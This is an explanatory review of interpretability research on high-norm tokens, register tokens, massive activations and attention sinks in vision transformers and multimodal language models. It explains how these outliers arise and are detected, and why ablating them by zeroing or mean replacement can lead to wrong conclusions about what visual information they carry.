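# High-norm tokens and massive activations as a source of error in visual-token ablation

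## Image tokens, registers, massive activations and ablation

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and keeps one vector of numbers for each square. Many multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures, place a vision transformer in front of a language model. Researchers often study what one of these vectors does by ablation, which means removing the vector, most simply by setting it to zero, and measuring which abilities the model loses.

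Ablation can mislead when it targets a small group of vectors that are far longer than the rest and often belong to plain background. Zeroing them can ruin the model's output, while in other experiments removing them changes almost nothing. It may be wrong to conclude from the first result that the vectors held particular visual information, or from the second that they held none. The outcome depends heavily on what the experimenter substitutes for the removed vectors and on how many layers have already processed the image.

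### From pixels to patch tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. The network divides an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² patches of P × P pixels each. It puts each patch's pixel values into one list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which gives a vector of fixed width D. It then adds a learned vector for the patch's position to produce the patch token. The sequence also includes a CLS ("classification") token, which starts out the same for every image and whose final state is used as a summary of the whole image.

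The tokens then pass through a stack of layers: 24 in the ViT-Large size, where D is 1,024. If z stands for the tokens' current vectors, each layer computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_new = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the next step uses it. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's existing vector instead of overwriting it, so each token keeps a running vector from the first layer to the last.

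Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors from each normalised vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to one, and token i receives the weighted sum of the values v_j. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads", and ViT-Large has 16 heads per layer.

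In a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other token. By the last layer, a token that began as a patch of sky may contain information from anywhere in the image, so its position in the grid is only weak evidence of its content.

### From patch tokens to visual tokens

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is a ViT-Large from CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network to give similar vectors to matching pictures and captions. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patch tokens. Only these patch tokens, and not the CLS token, go to the connector. The connector, a two-layer network also called an adapter, maps each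 patch token to the width of the language model's word vectors. In the larger of LLaVA-1.5's two versions, it turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 5,120, which are the visual tokens (*X-LLaVA*, 2024).

The connector in LLaVA-1.5 processes each token separately, so every visual token comes from exactly one patch token. Liu and colleagues mention other models that use a resampler to reduce the number of image vectors. In those models, a visual token need not correspond to any single image patch.

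The third piece is the language model, Vicuna, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes. It receives the visual and text tokens as one sequence. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model contains more than 95% of the whole model's parameters. Unlike the encoder, it uses a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When a question follows the image, its tokens can therefore attend to the visual tokens, but not the reverse.

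### Length, coordinate and attention received

The norm of a vector is its length, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_D²). A high-norm token is a patch token or visual token whose norm is far larger than those of the other tokens in the same image. There is no universal cutoff. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues described such patch tokens in several encoders. They picked a cutoff of 150 by hand for one encoder and warned that the value can vary across models. Neo and colleagues selected visual tokens whose norms were more than two standard deviations from the mean. Norms have to be compared only among image tokens, because visual tokens as a group enter the language model with higher norms than text tokens. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports this difference for video and audio input.

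*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines a massive activation as a single coordinate whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer's output. In LLaMA2-7B, a text-only language model, the paper reports at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 coordinates in a layer's output for short inputs. The largest had a magnitude of about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2.

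A massive activation gives a token a high norm, but a token can also have a high norm without one. For example, a hypothetical vector of 1,024 coordinates, each of magnitude 1, has a norm of 32. Raising one coordinate to 1,000 increases the norm to roughly 1,000, almost entirely because of that coordinate. Multiplying every coordinate by 31 instead gives a similar norm of 992, but no single coordinate stands out.

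An attention sink is a token to which other tokens give a large share of their attention, whatever the query. The name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which found that the first few tokens in language models drew far more attention than the rest. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant to the query, so the surplus attention has to go somewhere. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink as a token whose total received attention exceeds the average by a factor τ, and cite work that sets τ at 1,000. The average total is 1 and no total can exceed the number of tokens, so a sequence shorter than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink by that standard. The survey's definition also requires that the token carry little information.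 That condition is better left out of the definition here, because an ablation tries to establish whether these tokens carry information.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more workable threshold for image tokens. It defines a visual attention sink as a token that receives at least 100 times its uniform share of the attention on the image and lies outside the object the question is about. With 576 visual tokens, the uniform share is 0.17%, so a sink would receive at least 17%.

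Long vectors, massive coordinates and sinks often occur in the same token, which is why researchers use the terms interchangeably. But a token can have one of these properties without the others. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a token's norm identifies sinks in seven multimodal models. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen sink has a higher norm than a randomly chosen ordinary image token. It averaged 80% but fell to 25% in the worst case, where sinks usually had lower norms than ordinary image tokens.

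Sinks can also be divided into three types by origin. A text sink forms in the language model at a text position, usually the first. An encoder-born sink is an image token that is already a sink when it leaves the vision encoder, while a language-model-born sink is an image token that becomes one in the language model. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), encoder-born sinks hold coarse information about the whole scene.

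Darcet and colleagues added a few learned vectors, called register tokens, to the input of a vision transformer. These tokens correspond to no part of the image. They were added so that the network could use them in place of background patches, and the network discards them at the output. Neo and colleagues instead use "register tokens" for high-norm tokens that do belong to the image. From here on, "register token" means only the added kind. A register token may have a high norm or contain massive activations. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that registers remain positions in the sequence and can become sinks.

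### Kinds of ablation

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares four ways to overwrite a register token. Two other interventions, common in work on multimodal models, write no new vector.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What the network is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | Writes zeros over a token's vector, or over single coordinates | A token that is still in the sequence but starts again from nothing |
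| Mean replacement | Writes in an average over many images | A vector that is the same for every image |
| Matched noise | Writes in random numbers with the mean and variance of real activations | A vector of plausible size that comes from no image |
| Cross-image shuffle | Writes in the vector that the same token had for another image | A real vector with the wrong content |
| Deletion | Takes the token out of the sequence | The remaining tokens, among which attention now divides |
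| Attention blocking | Sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity, so that their weights become zero | The token itself, on which the chosen queries can no longer draw |

Mean ablation can be done in different ways. Parodi and colleagues calculated a separate mean for each layer from 5,000 images and inserted it after every layer from the second onward. Neo and colleagues calculated one mean vector from all the visual tokens of 50,000 images and used it at every position they ablated. They chose the mean to keep the norm of the image tokens and stay close to what the language model normally receives. The mean only roughly preserves the norm, because an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors are on average. Replacing a high-norm token with this mean removes its unusual length as well as its content. A mean taken over high-norm tokens alone might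 preserve much of that length.

The shuffle is also more disruptive than it sounds, because Parodi and colleagues drew a new permutation at each layer. A register could hold one image's vector at layer 5 and another's at layer 6. Each vector comes from a real image, but the network would never produce that sequence of vectors across layers.

A zeroed token keeps its place in the sequence, so later layers can still attend to it, whereas a deleted token can receive no attention. Token pruning also deletes image tokens, to save computation. Attention blocking is the most selective of the six. Neo and colleagues blocked attention between particular pairs of tokens over stretches of about ten layers, but information can still pass between a blocked pair through a third token.

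### The inference and its rival

Most ablation studies rest on the inference that if removing X makes ability Y fail, then X carries Y. For example, when a model names an object in its description but omits it after certain tokens are replaced, Neo and colleagues conclude that those tokens were crucial for identifying the object. Such a conclusion is a claim of localized visual function when X is a particular token, head or layer and Y is a specific piece of visual information.

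The rival explanation is that the inserted value caused the damage. A zero vector at a position where the network has never received one may disrupt its computation, and the disruption then spreads through every later layer. Parodi and colleagues compare the problem to lesion studies in neuroscience, where an injury to one area disrupts connected areas and makes the injured area look responsible for more than it is.

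LLaMA2-7B, a text-only model, shows that accuracy can depend on activations being large without depending on how they vary between inputs. When Sun and colleagues set the model's four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same activations to their mean values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The claim that "X carries Y" does not distinguish between these two kinds of dependence.

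A control with random targets does not show whether massive activations hold information about the input. Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. But changing an activation from 2,000 to zero is a much larger change than changing one from 0.2 to zero, so the comparison shows only that the massive activations are special. A better test is to keep the target fixed and change the replacement value. Parodi and colleagues cite research on language models in which the choice of replacement altered which components seemed to matter.

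The reverse inference, that a token carries no information if the model keeps an ability after the token is ablated, is no safer. Other tokens may hold the same information, or the task may not require it.

### Three places to intervene

An experimenter can ablate visual tokens inside the encoder, at the language model's input, or inside the language model. Ablating a token inside the encoder affects every other patch token through attention in the remaining layers. The encoder is also the only place to ablate register tokens that it discards at its output.

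Neo and colleagues replaced visual tokens at the language model's input, after the encoder had run. By that point, the other tokens have had up to 24 layers to absorb information from the target token, so removing it may have little effect even if it mattered earlier. The same reasoning applies at each successive layer of the language model. Interventions there can also be more selective. For example, Zhang and colleagues alter only the keys of sink tokens and leave their values unchanged.

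*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of the tokens that had high norms in the encoder, and that its own visual sinks arise separately. Selecting tokens for ablation by their encoder norm may therefore remove different parts of an image than selecting them by attention in the language model.

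## What norm measurements and probes show in vision encoders

### Where high-norm tokens appear

DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without labels or captions, and its patch tokens work well for tasks such as estimating depth. But LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without supervision, performed much worse on DINOv2 than on its predecessor, DINO. Darcet and colleagues discovered high-norm patch tokens while looking for the cause. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated spots, often over plain background, to which the CLS token attended strongly. The patch tokens at these spots had roughly ten times the norm of the others.

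In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patch norms lay between 0 and 100, and 2.37% exceeded the cutoff of 150. These outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. Size alone does not explain the outliers, because Darcet and colleagues also saw them in mid-sized versions of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, and DeiT-III, an encoder trained on labelled images. They could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers.

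Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tracked norms through a mid-sized OpenCLIP model over 1,000 images. The largest patch norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the CLS token's strong attention to particular patches followed. In this model, at least, tokens develop high norms before they become attention sinks.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any layer had mixed information between patches. The patches that later became high-norm tokens closely resembled their neighbours, as patches of sky or wall do. They were also more often near the border of the image, where photographs usually show background.

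Image content does not fully determine where high-norm tokens appear. In the original DINOv2, their positions across many images formed vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens exceeded the cutoff. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to a flaw in how the training code resized the position vectors. Correcting it removed the stripes, but high-norm tokens were still more common near the image border.

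### What linear probes recover

A probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes Wx + b from a token's vector x, where W and b are learned. If it predicts some property of the image well on new images, that property can be read from the vector.

Darcet and colleagues first tested how much local information DINOv2's patch tokens hold. A linear probe identified a patch's position in the grid 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, with an average distance of 0.79 from the true position, and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token, with an average distance of 5.09. A second probe, trained to reconstruct the patch's pixels, had an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

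High-norm tokens, however, carried more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens did. The team picked one token per image at random, either ordinary or high-norm, and trained a classifier to classify the whole image from that token alone. On a dataset of aircraft models, accuracy was 17.1% from an ordinary token and 79.1% from a high-norm token, close to the 87.3% from the CLS token. On car models, the figures were 10.8%, 85.2% and 91.5%. The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object categories. Accuracy there was 65.8% from an ordinary token, 69.0% from a high-norm token and 86.0% from the CLS token.

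The ImageNet gap depends heavily on the model and the choice of ordinary token. Jiang and colleagues ran the test on a smaller DINOv2 model and used the patch at the centre of the image as the ordinary token. Accuracy was 73.3% for the central patch, 84.5% for a high-norm token and 85.6% for the CLS token. The central patch is a strong baseline because it often shows part of the main object.

Darcet and colleagues proposed from these results that large, sufficiently trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. These tokens would then lose position and pixel detail as a side effect, because a patch that resembles its neighbours has little local information worth keeping.

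To test whether spare tokens would take over the role of high-norm patch tokens, as the hypothesis predicts, the team trained new models with register tokens. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared. On the aircraft dataset, a probe scored 71.1% from a single register, close to the 73.3% from a high-norm patch token in a comparable model without registers. Ordinary patch tokens scored about 15% in both models. This is good evidence that the registers took over whatever information the high-norm tokens held, but it doesn't show how much the rest of the network relies on that information.

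### Which claims replicated in 2026

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the measurements on more encoders and checked five claims.

In the giant DINOv2 model, the spots in the attention map were the high-norm tokens, and Darcet and colleagues treated the two as the same thing. In the next smaller model, however, some patches drew heavy attention without having a high norm at the output.

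The large models had high-norm tokens, but so did small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, which fall below the claimed threshold of about 300 million parameters. The base OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a larger version. Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, also found high-norm tokens in smaller models. These findings count against the 300-million threshold more than against Darcet and colleagues, who had tied the effect to size within DINOv2 and had reported outliers in mid-sized models of the other two families.

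The link between high-norm patches and redundant regions replicated in giant DINOv2, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. In giant DINOv2, high-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary ones to lie in low-information areas. The link was weak in Swin-S and absent in PVT-b2, both of which are hierarchical transformers. Unlike standard vision transformers, they reduce the resolution of the patch grid in stages.

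The table shows the probe results for each task, because the pattern differs between tasks. Each cell gives the value for ordinary tokens, then the value for high-norm tokens. Lower pixel error is better.

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (giant) | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
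| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S (small) | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

"High-norm" here means the top 2% of token norms in each model. Every model therefore has high-norm tokens, including DINOv2-S, whose norms show no separate group of outliers. DINOv2-S has a small classification gap, as expected if the effect depends on real outliers.

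The global half of the claim replicated well in the three standard encoders that have outliers, with gains of about 10 to 18 percentage points, and the loss of pixel detail replicated too. The loss of position information is clear only in giant DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support, but probes identified the exact position slightly more often from its high-norm tokens than from its ordinary ones. The high-norm tokens did worse only on average distance from the true position, at 6.38 against 3.87. Always guessing the centre would have scored 5.35. In DeiT3-M, high-norm tokens did worse on exact position but better on average distance.

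The perfect position score in PVT-b2 may mean less than it seems to, because the model's final grid has only 49 positions and the top 2% of tokens by norm is about one token per image. If the highest-norm token were always in the same position, a probe could get every position right from the norm alone. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead attribute the score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information.

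The team could test the last claim, that registers clean up attention maps without reducing accuracy, only on DINOv2. The accuracy part held at all four model sizes, and in the giant model ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.90% to 87.29%. Bach and colleagues describe the effect of registers in small models as only partial. Baxevanakis and colleagues also gave a classifier the registers along with the CLS token and the average patch token. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that most of what registers hold about the image's category is also available from the other two.

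A high norm does not reliably indicate which tokens hold global information. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, located the patch token most similar to the final CLS token and checked whether it lay on the labelled object. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, it lay on the object in 42.7% of images. Adding registers removed the high norms but barely changed the figure, which was 41.5%. A convolutional network, which has no attention, reached 68.4%. Blanking out the most CLS-like half of the patches in the input image did not reduce accuracy, but blanking out the least CLS-like patches reduced it sharply. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens generally, and that high norms are a late symptom of this. If so, removing only the high-norm tokens leaves many other background tokens with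 similar content.

### Image-specific content or a constant vector

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same tokens in giant DINOv2, namely that they "primarily contain no input information", whether local or global. Over 500 images, high-norm tokens had an average norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for the others. Within an image they pointed in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1° between them, compared with 72.8° between patch tokens in general. The average high-norm tokens of two different images were only 5.5° apart.

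They could also predict the direction without showing the network an image. They considered an input of a single token, for which the softmax weight is always one and attention is almost a fixed linear map. They then fitted a linear map to each MLP and multiplied all the maps together up to a given layer. Repeated multiplication tends to turn any starting vector towards the direction that the combined map stretches most. After layer 20, this direction was very close to that of the real high-norm tokens. Sun and colleagues give a similar account of massive activations in vision transformers, describing them as constant biases for attention.

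Two very long vectors can differ greatly even when the angle between them is small. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5° apart differ by a vector of length 2 × 434 × sin(2.75°), or about 42. That is nearly three quarters of the length of an ordinary token, which leaves ample room for information about the image.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, explain how both sets of measurements can be right. They examined the register token with the largest norm in giant DINOv2, just before the last layer. Its cosine similarity between images averaged 0.9989, as if the vector were constant, but a few very large coordinates dominated the calculation. For example, if one coordinate is 1,000 in every image and each of 1,023 others is 1 or −1 at random, two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.999, even though all but one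 of their coordinates are unrelated.

The model applies layer normalisation to this raw vector before attention, and Lappe and Giese found that this step scaled the outlier coordinates down. Dividing a vector by its standard deviation scales every coordinate by the same factor, so the relative change must come from the separate weight that layer normalisation learns for each coordinate. The matrices that produce keys and values can then suppress the outlier coordinates further. A linear probe can also suppress them, since W can give those coordinates little weight. Darcet and colleagues' probes could therefore find image-specific content in vectors that Wang and colleagues measured as nearly identical when comparing raw directions.

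This removes the contradiction and suggests that a high-norm token has a large, nearly constant component and a smaller one that varies with the image, and that an ablation could affect the two separately. Lappe and Giese examined register tokens, not high-norm patch tokens, but their finding plausibly extends to patch tokens because the two kinds score similarly in probes.

Comparing token norms can miss a large constant component if every token has it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that registers resolved the problem of high-norm patch tokens in DINOv3, but that a few coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter model still grew exceptionally large. These coordinates were large in every patch and image, while the norms stayed stable from patch to patch.

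### Attention maps in large models

Registers give cleaner attention maps, and it is tempting to read a clean map as a picture of where the network got its information. In the last layer, the attention output for the CLS token is

o = Σ_patches a_i v_i + Σ_registers a_j v_j

where a is an attention weight and v a value vector. The map displays only the patch weights a_i. It explains the output if the second sum is small.

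Lappe and Giese measured how the CLS token's attention was split between patches and registers in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the two smaller models, the CLS token attended mainly to patches. In the two larger ones, it attended more to registers, and in the giant model the split varied so much that the CLS token gave the patches almost no attention in some images.

A large weight on a register would matter little if its value vector were short, so Lappe and Giese went beyond observation and recomputed the output with only one of the two sums. They compared the results with the full output using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

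CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

Each row of X is the full output for one image minus the mean over images, and Y is built the same way from the partial outputs. XXᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of images, and CKA equals 1 when XXᵀ and YYᵀ match up to scale. In the two smaller models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match weakened as model size increased, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output better than the patch-only output did. For one example image, the patch-only and full outputs were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092.

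In a second test, classifiers trained on the full output did poorly on the patch-only output of the larger models. This result is harder to interpret, because dropping the registers may shift the vector away from those the classifiers were trained on, even if the information is still there. CKA avoids part of this problem because it subtracts the average, which cancels any shift that is the same for all images.

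Models without registers can also bypass the patches through the CLS token's own residual stream. In giant DINOv2, this residual was much larger than what the last layer's attention added from the patches, and the CLS token was already close to its final state one layer before the end.

In large models, the registers and the CLS token still have to get local information from the patches in earlier layers, and a last-layer attention map does not show that process. A bright patch on the map is therefore weak evidence that ablating it would remove the model's information about that part of the image. Patches that look dark may also have contributed a great deal several layers earlier.

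### Information that can be read and information that is used

The probe results show that high-norm tokens contain global information, but not whether the network uses it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier experiments that removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the task. A probe's performance did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information. Such a test has to change the vector, so its result can depend on the replacement chosen. Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing registers overstates how much a network depends on their contents.

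Attention passes on only a token's value vector, so a high-norm token could attract heavy attention and still pass on little if that vector is short. When Darcet and colleagues mapped the keys, queries and values of OpenCLIP, the outliers stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the high-norm tokens of OpenCLIP-B had unusually short value vectors in the last block. Both observations come from inspecting maps of a few images, and Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across encoders.

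The layer at which tokens are probed also matters. Darcet and colleagues probed them at the encoder's output, after the last attention step, when no other token in the encoder can attend to them. A patch token's content at that point has an effect only if something outside the encoder receives it, as when a connector passes a language model a sink token that formed in the encoder.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with interventions. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then copied a token's vector from the run on one image into the same layer of the run on another. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token did not change the model's answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying that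 token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Tokens with low probe scores also affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens only poorly. But when Huang and Chang copied the token of a shape that appeared in both images from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the network's answer changed from one to two. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a token can be removed safely. The experiment used one small network, synthetic images and 20 image pairs, so it shows that probe scores and a token's effect on the answer can disagree, but not how often they do in encoders like CLIP or DINOv2.

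## How outlier image tokens arise and are detected inside the language model

### Encoder-born and language-model-born sinks

Outlier image tokens can form in a multimodal model's encoder, its language model, or both. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B by where they first become outliers. It counts a token as an encoder-born sink if the token already has a very large value in coordinate 650 of its vector just before the connector. A language-model-born sink looks ordinary at that point and develops a massive activation later, in coordinate 1415 or 2533 of the language model's vectors.

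Sink tokens that arise in the vision encoder have a high norm there because a few of their coordinates are very large. LLaVA-1.5's two-layer connector has no residual connection to carry the vector through unchanged, so it spreads these large values over many output coordinates. The token then enters the language model with a high norm but no single dominant coordinate. By contrast, sinks that arise in the language model have massive activations in the same coordinates as the text sink, and the residual stream carries these activations to later layers.

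Encoder-born and language-model-born sinks both received much more attention per token than ordinary visual tokens, and probes could extract more information about the scene from them. But "ablate the sink tokens" can mean removing either set, depending on how the sinks are detected. Neo and colleagues' rule selects unusually long vectors at the language model's input, before language-model-born sinks have formed, so it can find only encoder-born sinks. Searching a few layers later for large values in coordinates 1415 and 2533 will find mainly language-model-born sinks. That second set can change from layer to layer, so an experimenter who removes it has to specify both the layer and the detection rule.

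### Two ratios for detecting a massive activation

*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) searches for massive activations on image tokens, which it calls visual spikes, in 25 open multimodal models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model builds on a language model trained only on text. The text sink in that language model has its massive activation in one or two fixed coordinates. The paper looks for visual spikes in the same coordinates of the image tokens.

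Let x_i be the vector of image token i at some layer, and let P_i be its largest magnitude in those coordinates. The layer ratio, which follows Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation, is

Ψ_i = P_i / median(|x_j[k]|)

with the median taken over all tokens j and all coordinates k in the layer. The token ratio, which Kang and colleagues proposed in *See What You Are Told* (2025), is

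φ_i = P_i / RMS(x_i)

where RMS(x_i) is the root mean square of the token's own D coordinates, or ‖x_i‖/√D. Ngnawé's team counted a spike when Ψ was at least 1,000 and P_i at least 100 somewhere in the deepest 60% of the layers. The usual threshold for φ is 20.

The token ratio works poorly for extreme values because the large coordinate also raises the denominator. For example, in a layer whose median magnitude is 1, a token might have 4,096 coordinates, all of magnitude 1 except one. If that coordinate is 22, φ is 20.8 and the token passes the threshold, although Ψ is only 22. Raising the coordinate to 1,000 increases φ to 63.9, but raising it to 10,000 barely changes φ further, because φ can never exceed √D, which is 64 here.

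In 21 of the 25 models, φ ≥ 20 flagged 83 to 100% of the image tokens, whereas Ψ ≥ 1,000 flagged at most 1% in any model. The token ratio φ flags so many because most models have a moderately raised value in these coordinates on every image token, and φ does not compare a token with its neighbours. Kang and colleagues set the threshold of 20 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it flags only 1.3% of image tokens.

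Ngnawé and colleagues could not fix the token ratio by changing its threshold. Detecting the typical spike in Qwen2.5-VL-32B requires a threshold of at most 47.0, but image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has no spikes, reach 86.1. Setting a separate threshold for each vector width also fails, because LLaVA-1.5-13B has the same width as Qwen2.5-VL-32B and no spikes, but would need a threshold above 58.7 to avoid false detections.

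Removing every token with φ ≥ 20 would delete nearly the whole image in most of these models. The model would probably fail, but its failure would not be evidence about sinks.

### The census of 25 models

Each model processed 300 everyday photographs from COCO. Fifteen models formed no visual spikes, and the other ten formed them on 1.7% to 100% of the images, depending on the model. The table lists these ten with their text-only base models and the layers, counted from 0, that write the massive activations.

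| Text-only base | Multimodal model | Images with a spike (%) | Layer, text sink | Layer, image token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.3 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | 16.3 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.7 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 61.7 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Molmo2-8B | 100.0 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | InternVL3.5-14B | 69.0 | 6 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.7 | 6 | 43 |
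| Qwen3-32B | InternVL3.5-38B | 1.7 | 6 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0 | 6 | 38 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Pixtral-12B | 99.7 | 2 | 2 |

The split does not depend on the exact threshold, because the highest Ψ in any of the fifteen models without spikes was 877, while each of the other ten reached at least 5,278. In nine of those ten, a single token usually stood far above the rest. The exception was Molmo2-8B, which typically had seven spikes per image.

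LLaVA-1.5-7B is among the fifteen, even though Choi and colleagues found sinks in it that arise in the language model. The results are compatible because Choi and colleagues used a lower threshold, chosen for each model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's peak Ψ was between 500 and 1,000 on 294 of the 300 images. It therefore has a few outlier tokens per image, but the highest Ψ values in the ten spiking models are 6 to 37 times higher than its own. Ablation results from LLaVA-1.5 may therefore not carry over to models with much larger activations.

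The census was meant to count only spikes that arise inside the language model, so it excluded tokens that already had a value of 100 or more in the relevant coordinates when they entered the model. This filter may fail to exclude some sinks that arise in the vision encoder, because a connector like LLaVA's spreads their large values over many coordinates.

Ngnawé and colleagues also measured attention separately, counting an image token as a sink when it received at least 30% of the text's attention to the image. In nine of the ten spiking models, a sink formed on about 97% of inputs with a spike, almost always at the spike token, and on under 1% of inputs without a spike. In the tenth, Molmo2-8B, a sink formed on only 24 to 34% of inputs with a spike, perhaps because its several spike tokens divide the attention. LLaVA-1.5-13B has no massive activations on image tokens by the census's standard,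 but it still formed a sink on 50 of 297 questions in one task.

### How one layer writes the spike

In each of the ten models, the MLP of a single layer raises an image token's coordinate from the tens into the thousands. The MLP first computes

h(x) = σ(Gx̃) ⊙ Ux̃

where x̃ is the token's normalised vector, G and U are learned matrices, σ is a smooth gating function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. It then adds w_d · h(x) to coordinate d of the token, where w_d is a learned row of weights. The trigger direction t is the direction of input that produces the largest such addition:

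t = the unit vector u that maximises s · w_d · h(u)

with s = 1 or −1 according to the sign of the observed spike. Apart from this sign, the calculation uses only the layer's weights and no images.

Because h multiplies two functions of the same input, the output grows roughly with the square of the alignment. If c is the cosine between a token's vector and t, the addition is about Mc², where M is the largest possible addition. In layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, M is about 79,600. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which is built on that model, the spike token typically reached the MLP with a cosine of 0.28, and the closest other image token with 0.02. These cosines give additions of about 6,200 and 32. Ngnawé and colleagues measured a median of 6,092 for spike tokens. A 14-fold difference in alignment therefore produces a nearly 200-fold difference in output, which helps explain why one token spikes and its neighbours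 do not. After that layer, the residual stream carries the large value almost to the end of the network.

Removing the component along t from the MLP's input eliminated spikes on clean images in six of the ten models, while removing a random direction had no effect. This supports the view that the trigger causes the spikes.

The text sink forms in a related way. The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, and the early layers push it towards the trigger direction of an early MLP. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the token's coordinate jumps from 20 to 13,440 at layer 6. To see why image tokens do not spike there, the team placed single vectors at the first position of Qwen3-VL-4B's language model. Image vectors at their normal length of about 40 produced a massive activation 0.5% of the time, but the same vectors shortened to 1.1, the length of a typical word vector, produced one every time.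 The early layers add vectors of length 20 to 34, which redirect a short starting vector but leave a long one pointing mostly in its original direction.

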